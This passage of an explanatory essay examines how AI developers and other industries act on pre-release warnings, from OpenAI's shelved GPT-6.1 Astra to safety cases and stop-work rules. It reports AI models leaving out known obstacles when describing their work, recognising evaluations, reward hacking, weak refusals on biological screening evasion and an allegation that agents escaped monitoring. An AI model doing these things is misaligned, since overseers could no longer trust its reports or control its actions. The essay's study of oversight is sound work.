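It is also unknown whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have caused serious harm. OpenAI explains in *How we measure alignment* that its evaluations are proxies for behaviour in ordinary use and can overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour. In one of its studies, models that often "metagamed", or reasoned about what a test was meant to detect, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in use, so the scores were informative, but a model that fails a test can do less damage in use than the result suggests.

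The comparison with the predecessor is uncertain too. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. But according to Mint, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Whether a model counts as "worse than its predecessor" can therefore depend on the test.

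OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after shelving GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) described the work in between as an effort to establish stronger safeguards. In its published assessment, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI said the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

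That is awkward for OpenAI, because the way GPT-6.1 reported its work was one of the two reasons Jain gave for holding it back. The fault may have been much milder in GPT-6.2, or OpenAI may have decided that improvements elsewhere made up for it. Without comparable scores for the model OpenAI shelved, outsiders cannot tell whether the delay fixed the problem or only reduced it. Zvi also distrusted the similar scores because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated.

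An independent test by the testing company Gray Swan had a more favourable result. It looked for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a gap in a test instead of doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8 per cent of cases across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model compared, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. Reward hacking is a form of dishonesty, but a different fault from failing to tell a user about an obstacle.

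### Other releases that OpenAI changed or postponed

OpenAI had already slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in August, when its tests could not rule out that the model had reached a cyberattack threshold the company had set in advance. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

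OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and added monitoring that could stop potentially unauthorised activity. It also concluded that the model had reached the threshold, so by the company's own measure the August warning was not a false alarm. On 3 September, 27 days after disclosing the problem, OpenAI ended the delay and began offering the model to a limited set of organisations. It kept the most powerful cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

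In July 2026 OpenAI had also disclosed an earlier pause of an internal model designed to carry out tasks that take many steps by itself. Pausing an internal model is easier than postponing a product, because no customers are waiting for it.

An outside warning changed GPT-6.2 Astra without any public delay. SecureBio, an organisation that tests whether AI models could help someone misuse biology, got access to the model on 26 October and sent OpenAI its preliminary findings four days later. The variant it tested lacked the separate software that normally screens for dangerous biological requests. This variant rarely refused to help with evading biological screening, whereas earlier models tested the same way had refused more often.

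OpenAI then supplied an updated variant, which refused every request in that test. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received new configurations on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. Every variant with the full safeguards intended for the public had refused throughout, so the fault alone would not have exposed ordinary users, but it would have mattered if the screening software had failed or someone had bypassed it.

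This was an easy warning to act on. OpenAI had invited the testers, they could state the fault as a refusal rate, and engineers could check the repair by running the same requests again. The preliminary findings arrived more than two weeks before the release, and fixing the model did not require removing a feature that users liked.

It is harder to tell whether warnings stopped ChatGPT's "adult mode". In March 2026, OpenAI shelved the feature, which would have allowed sexual conversations. Staff had questioned whether it suited the company's mission, and OpenAI had struggled to stop the system from generating illegal content. There were also worries about emotional dependence and about children gaining access. But investors considered the project a risky distraction from more profitable business products, and the company was changing its strategy. The warnings may well have influenced OpenAI's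 decision, but this is weak evidence that it would listen to similar objections to a product its investors wanted.

### Microsoft's delay of Recall

Microsoft postponed Recall, a feature for new Windows computers, in June 2024 after outsiders showed how it could go wrong. Recall takes frequent pictures of the screen so that users can later search for anything they have seen. Microsoft had announced it on 20 May and planned to release it on 18 June.

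Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher formerly of Microsoft, examined an early version and found that Recall stored the text from these pictures in an ordinary database, which malicious software on the computer could read and copy. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published a small program called TotalRecall that extracted the data automatically, so anyone who doubted the warning could check it.

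On 7 June Microsoft said it would encrypt Recall's database, make people confirm their identity before searching it, and leave the feature off unless users turned it on. Six days later it postponed the general release and said volunteers in its Windows testing programme would try Recall first. The feature reached the wider public in April 2025, about ten months late.

Neither researcher had any authority over the release, and managers tend to discount bad news from people whose job does not include reporting it. A working demonstration overcomes much of that difficulty, because managers do not have to trust the person giving it. Gupta had also described behaviour that an engineer could try to reproduce, but she posted on a support forum, while the researchers' findings appeared in the technology press, where Microsoft's customers could read them.

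Microsoft also had a particular reason to avoid a security scandal. In April 2024 a US government review board severely criticised the company's security after Chinese hackers broke into officials' email accounts. In May its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to put security above other priorities. On the day Microsoft postponed Recall, its president, Brad Smith, was answering questions in Congress about the hack.

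The delay did not remove every fault. In December 2024 the technology site Tom's Hardware tested a preview and found that Recall still recorded some credit card numbers, despite a filter meant to keep out sensitive information. But the researchers had mainly complained that other software could easily read the database, and Microsoft had changed that part of the design before releasing Recall widely.

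### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text in convincing English, but published only a small version. The company's own staff feared that people would use the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), to write misleading news stories, impersonate others and produce spam or abuse in bulk. They described these dangers clearly but had little evidence of how likely each was. The warning was effective because the people who gave it also controlled the release.

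OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Companies have since released far more capable models to the public, and people now often cite the caution over GPT-2 as an example of an exaggerated warning.

Some researchers thought so at the time. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making it harder for other scientists to reproduce its work. Withholding the model also had limited effect. In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. By then, OpenAI was holding back a model only slightly more convincing than the one it had already published that month. In a survey by researchers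 at Cornell University, people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the published version.

OpenAI's defenders could answer that the company had called its decision an experiment and admitted it was unsure the decision was right. The delay gave researchers time to study how to detect machine-written text, and a staged release let OpenAI look for misuse of a weaker model before publishing a stronger one. The company also wanted AI researchers to discuss when to withhold a model before they built one that was truly dangerous.

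Hindsight bias also affects this case, because knowing that no disaster followed makes the danger look smaller than it did in February 2019. The staged release might have prevented some misuse, but the students' version weakens that argument. Their comparable model was freely available for more than two months before OpenAI's, with no known wave of abuse.

Weighing the expected harm from misuse against the harm from delay is a fairer way to judge the decision. If OpenAI had put the chance of serious misuse at 2 per cent, withholding the model would have made sense only if the misuse would do at least 50 times as much harm as the delay, and only if withholding the model would prevent it. The second condition was less likely to hold, because OpenAI had published enough about its method for others to copy it. A short delay to study the model was reasonable, but the case for withholding it in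 the later months was poor, even given what people knew in the summer of 2019.

### The figures that companies do not publish

No AI company publishes how many warnings it receives about its releases, how many it overrides and how those releases turn out. Without these figures, outsiders cannot replace the invented percentages in the Bayes calculation with real ones. The missing cases are mostly dull, such as updates that a tester disliked but users accepted without trouble. Reporters have no reason to cover these updates, and companies have no reason to issue statements about them.

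The stopped releases that outsiders know about are also a biased sample. A company may announce a delay because doing so makes it look responsible, or because customers were expecting the product. If an engineer persuades a manager to drop a bad, unannounced update, the public never learns that the warning worked. Overruled warnings usually come out through leaks and lawsuits after a failure. A count of the famous cases on each side would therefore reflect publicity more than how companies treat warnings.

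Even with complete records, a company that stops a release may be unable to tell whether it prevented a disaster or responded to a false alarm, because it does not find out what would have happened. OpenAI can examine GPT-6.1 Astra further in its laboratories, but it cannot observe the millions of conversations the public would have had with it.

Companies could still learn a lot from their own updates. Suppose a company records 200 updates, of which ten prove seriously faulty, and testers had flagged six of those ten. With so few faulty updates, the true share that testers catch could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent. But if testers had also flagged 19 of the 190 sound updates, their false alarm rate would probably be between 6 and 15 per cent. To collect these numbers, the company would have to write down every warning before the release, including the vague ones, and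 later check how each update turned out.

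## Release rules that give warnings force

A company that records its testers' warnings will gradually learn how far to trust them, but it will launch many updates in the meantime. Before the next launch, it needs to set a rule for what happens when someone raises a concern. OpenAI adopted several such rules after the GPT-4o episode, and older safety-critical industries have others that AI companies have barely tried.

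### OpenAI's promises of May 2025

In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or unreliability, as possible reasons to block a launch. It would block a launch based on testers' impressions even if the A/B results were good. It would also add sycophancy evaluations to its pre-release tests, let volunteers try an "alpha" version of some updates, and announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations.

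The promise about sycophancy evaluations is the easiest to check. In August 2025 OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5, a report on the model's safety tests. In it, the new default model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying ones. OpenAI was now measuring the sycophancy its April test had missed, but outsiders still don't know what score would have stopped the launch.

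The promises covered launches but not models already in use. When users complained about losing GPT-4o, OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days, although by the company's own score it was nearly three times as sycophantic as its replacement.

That August, OpenAI also announced a small change to make GPT-5 warmer and said it had found no rise in sycophancy in internal tests. This was more open than its handling of the April update, but the announcement included no figures, so users could not check the result.

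OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a model's behaviour can now block its launch. According to Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Altman treated the decision on CNBC as the normal course of business. Yet OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI has not said how serious a behavioural fault must be to stop a launch.

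GPT-6.1 Astra did not test the promise to block a release on testers' impressions, because staff also had poor scores to cite. A real test would require a model that scored well but left testers uneasy, and outsiders seldom hear of one. The nearest public example is an internal OpenAI model built for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited use of the model exposed failures that the company's evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and later restored limited access. Staff could describe these failures, however, which makes them easier to act on than a feeling.

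The alpha phase is the hardest promise to verify. OpenAI planned it only "in some cases", so a launch without one breaks no promise.

The promises also did not cover how OpenAI tested unreleased models. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, reported that two employees emailed top executives months before the attack on Hugging Face, worried that OpenAI was not monitoring new models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time, and the employees said no new security measures followed. The reporters saw the messages, so this is better evidence than recollection alone. It suggests that OpenAI had changed its rules for one kind of decision, but that a launch date could still outweigh a warning in another.

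Outsiders may soon be able to check more. Transluce, one of the four independent evaluators, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, ITPro reported. Another, Apollo Research, has a team of six working inside the company for four months. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

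### A list of hazards with named owners

Many warnings fail because no specific person has to answer them. Safety engineers therefore keep a hazard log, where they describe each reported hazard, estimate its likelihood and severity, and name the person responsible for it. Each entry stays open until that person shows that the hazard is gone or someone with enough authority accepts the remaining risk in writing. Under MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety, a programme manager can accept a medium risk, but only a top procurement official can accept a high one.

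With a log, the support worker who read Deepa Gupta's complaint would have had to enter it even if she didn't understand it, and somebody would then have had to find out what Sydney was. At Cruise, employees had already estimated that a car would drive into an occupied construction pit about once every four years. With a log, a named manager would have had to accept that figure, and a higher one whenever the fleet grew.

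In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman recommends tracking rare but severe hazards until they are resolved, rather than waiting for them to occur on public roads. The outside investigation did not cover Cruise's backlog of unresolved hazards, so he could not tell whether the company had recorded and accepted the risks behind the dragging or had never recorded them. The case therefore can't show whether such tracking would have worked.

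The main drawback is the volume of entries. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users complained, OpenAI would have 50,000 complaints a week. Staff or software would have to group them before assigning owners, and an unusual complaint could be overlooked at that point, much as Gupta's was on the forum.

### Formal dissent and the authority to stop work

While the shuttle Columbia was in orbit in 2003, NASA engineers wanted pictures of the wing that foam had struck, but managers did not obtain them. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling this decision "bordering on irresponsible" but never sent it to the managers.

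NASA later set up a formal dissent process for such disagreements. Both sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations, and send the document to the next manager up. The manager above that one is also informed. The dissenter receives the decision in writing and can appeal as far as the head of the agency.

NASA's process makes it harder for someone to soften a warning before it reaches senior leaders. Under that process, Google's reviewers would have had to approve the version of their Bard evaluation that senior leaders saw.

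Formal dissent alone does not stop a launch. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer both opposed the next flight of the shuttle Discovery because more foam might break off. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, approved the flight. The two men recorded their objections but did not appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Everybody knew who had accepted the risk and why. Discovery returned safely, though that does not prove Griffin was right.

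Some industries let workers stop a dangerous job without persuading anyone first. Since 2013, US rules for offshore oil and gas have given everyone on a platform the authority to stop work when danger is imminent, without fear of reprisal. A designated person decides when work can resume. The rules followed the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion, which killed 11 people. The rig's owner, Transocean, already had a stop-work policy, but this authority is of little use if workers don't recognise the danger or are reluctant to stop work.

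Toyota's factories use a gentler version. A worker who pulls a cord summons a team leader, and the production line stops only if they can't solve the problem within a short time. Most pulls cause little disruption, so workers can pull the cord even when they might be wrong.

OpenAI introduced a similar rule for its own research after the attack on Hugging Face. Software monitors models as they use tools during training and evaluation, and alerts staff to likely violations of critical security boundaries. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI estimated that the system adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it monitors.

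The rule places the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Cruise's leaders cited a lack of data as a reason to keep the fleet running, but under a 30-minute rule it would have been a reason to stop. Koopman likewise argues that a company should automatically suspend operations after a high-profile accident so that its staff can concentrate on finding the cause.

A time limit also deals with alerts that nobody reads. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. The allegation is untested. If the signs were missed rather than ignored, a rule that relies on staff noticing them would not have helped, but an automatic pause might have.

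### Safety cases

A safety case extends the same burden of proof to a whole product. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain began requiring one for every offshore oil platform after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

Koopman originated UL 4600, a 2020 standard for automated vehicles. It is built around a safety case, in which a company makes claims about its vehicles, explains why they should be believed and supplies evidence for an independent assessor to review. The standard sets no maximum crash rate and requires no particular road test.

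Cruise might have claimed that its cars did not put road workers at unreasonable risk around construction pits. To support this, it would have had to show that the cars recognised cones, avoided known sites and got remote help in time. Its employees' estimate would have counted against the claim, so managers who wanted to keep the cars on the road would have had to explain why the estimated rate was acceptable.

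UL 4600 also calls for companies to keep checking their claims after launch. Suppose a company's safety case assumes that its cars stay at least two metres from an open pit, and a car stops within inches of workers in the pit. Even if nobody is hurt, the assumption has failed, and the company has to reconsider its safety case rather than count the near miss as a success.

OpenAI proposed something similar for training in September 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company argued that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

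Under the proposal, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each document, and any of them could veto the training run. Those in charge of training would be accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Staff would also be asked for dissents in the form of "pre-mortems", in which they imagine that a project has failed and explain how. This is easier for someone with a vague worry than proving that the project is unsafe.

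Zvi thought the proposal would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried it out in full, though still not enough for very advanced systems. He wanted a model's attempt to misbehave to count as an incident even when a safeguard prevented it.

The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, as The Indian Express pointed out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A decision on whether to release a flattering chatbot would therefore still depend mainly on the promises of May 2025. In November 2026 OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements slowed releases. It is too early to know whether the requirements also prevent bad releases.

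Safety cases have a mixed record in other fields. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, but the official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that about 40 per cent of the hazards in it were still marked "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified". The people preparing the case had assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service must be safe, and they wrote the documents to confirm this.

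AI companies could easily do the same. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says the methods are still at an early stage and that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous capabilities. Developers and regulators also need enough qualified reviewers, because without them a long safety case may only make a weak argument look thorough.

### Staged rollout with stopping thresholds

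Some faults will get past any review, and a staged rollout limits how many people they reach. In April 2025 OpenAI had already released its update to all users by the time it recognised the problem. If it had kept the update to 1 per cent of users until then, about 5 million people would have received it.

The company should decide before launch what would stop it. For a chatbot, it could set one limit on the share of sampled conversations that validate a delusion, and another on written complaints about the same fault. If staff choose the limits only after seeing the results, they can always find a reason to wait for more data. The plan must also name who acts when the product crosses a limit, and that person must know how long a reversal takes.

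This approach suits faults that a company can undo. A user who received a flattering answer about a business plan on Thursday could get a better one on Tuesday, which would help unless they had already spent their savings. The harm from sexualised images made with Grok cannot be undone. If xAI had given the editing tools to 1 per cent of users and they had used them at the same rate, Grok would still have made about 21 images a day that appeared to show children, based on the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate. A threshold that stopped the rollout after the first such image would not have protected the child in it.

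A small first stage can also miss rare accidents. With a tenth of its fleet, Cruise would have expected a car to drive into an occupied pit once in 40 years. It would have learned almost nothing from a year without such an accident, but might have taken the result as permission to expand. Cruise would have had to base its threshold on something more common, such as abrupt stops near roadworks.

### A 48-hour rule for a vague warning

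None of these rules quite fits a tester who thinks that a model feels slightly off. The remark is too vague for a hazard log to say much about, and stopping the launch indefinitely would be out of proportion. A company could write a rule for this situation:

1. Any expert tester can delay a launch for 48 hours by filing a short note. The tester doesn't have to name the fault.
2. An investigator from outside the team that built the update collects the conversations that troubled the tester and writes down several possible explanations.
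3. Staff put 200 relevant prompts to both the old and new versions. Reviewers who don't know which is which mark the worse answer in each pair, or call it a tie.
4. If the new version is worse in at least 60 per cent of the pairs that are not ties, the launch waits until the team has found and fixed the cause.
5. If the check finds nothing, the launch goes ahead in small stages. If the investigator hasn't finished, it waits. An executive can overrule either result only in writing, with reasons.

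Suppose 80 of the 200 pairs are ties. The new version then fails if it gives the worse answer in at least 72 of the other 120. If the two versions were equally good, this would happen only about 2 per cent of the time. If the new version really gave the worse answer in 65 per cent of untied pairs, the check would catch it about nine times in ten.

In April 2025, this would have had a good chance of revealing the flattery. Staff already knew of the risk, so the investigator would probably have tested for sycophancy early. A few dozen prompts like the one about the cereal cafe might have been enough to reveal it.

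The comparison would have been less useful if the previous version had been nearly as flattering, because the two versions might have tied on most prompts. The company would still need a guardrail metric with an absolute limit.

Two days is also too short to reveal slow effects such as dependence, and 200 prompts would not reliably reveal a rare fault. If the new version validated something dangerous in 0.2 per cent of ordinary conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in 200 would be about one in three. The investigator could improve those odds by writing prompts to provoke the fault, but only after guessing what to look for. The rule also has no effect unless the tester raises a concern.

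Even if testers had objected to all five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, the rule would have added only ten days of waiting in total, plus the investigators' work. The rule would be much more burdensome for a company that releases small changes every day, and testers there would have to save their notes for changes to a model's behaviour.

### Vetoes, written records and waivers

People with a veto may use it too often, because others will blame them for a harmful launch but seldom for a delay. Adding reviewers with vetoes stops more sound training runs, but also more bad ones. If three people each veto 10 per cent of sound runs and 60 per cent of bad ones, and their mistakes are independent, together they will stop about 27 per cent of sound runs and let through about 6 per cent of bad ones.

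Real reviewers read the same documents and talk to each other, so both effects would be smaller. Zvi wanted OpenAI to extend the vetoes to the board and to technical staff, because senior managers may share the same blind spots. A company can discourage careless vetoes by having each one expire unless its holder gives reasons. False alarms are a good reason for such limits, but not for leaving the decision entirely to the people who want to launch.

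Written records can make people less frank. A tester might tell a colleague that a model feels wrong but hesitate to put it in a permanent file, especially when lawyers may later read it in court. American aviation has partly addressed this problem since 1976 by letting pilots report mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. An AI company could similarly keep the tester's name out of the main record, though the investigator would still need the name to follow up.

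Staff also have to believe that the company won't punish them for giving warnings. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. The researchers alleged that the company had used a pretext to punish them for being outspoken or working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). They also warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues.

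OpenAI replied that the three safety researchers it fired had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express reported in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* that the company referred to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Employees who are equally unsure may decide it is safer not to file a dissent, even if the dismissals were justified.

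Executives can usually waive these rules, which is their most serious weakness. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval from its joint safety board with OpenAI. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The adjustment must not raise the overall level of risk, but OpenAI itself judges whether it does.

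Banning waivers would be unrealistic, since rules can't cover every situation. A company can instead make granting one uncomfortable by requiring a signature, a written reason and a copy to the board before the launch. Directors would then learn of a waiver while they could still reverse the decision, instead of hearing about it from an employee after a meeting, as Tasha McCauley reportedly did.

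Only a law can impose a requirement that a company cannot waive. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) set out OpenAI's support for mandatory national safety rules that depend on what a model can do. But a legal requirement can also be weak. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed American framework that would require CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI, to evaluate advanced models before release. CAISI could not block a launch, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation was not finished by a deadline. An understaffed agency would miss deadlines, which would allow models to be released without a completed evaluation.
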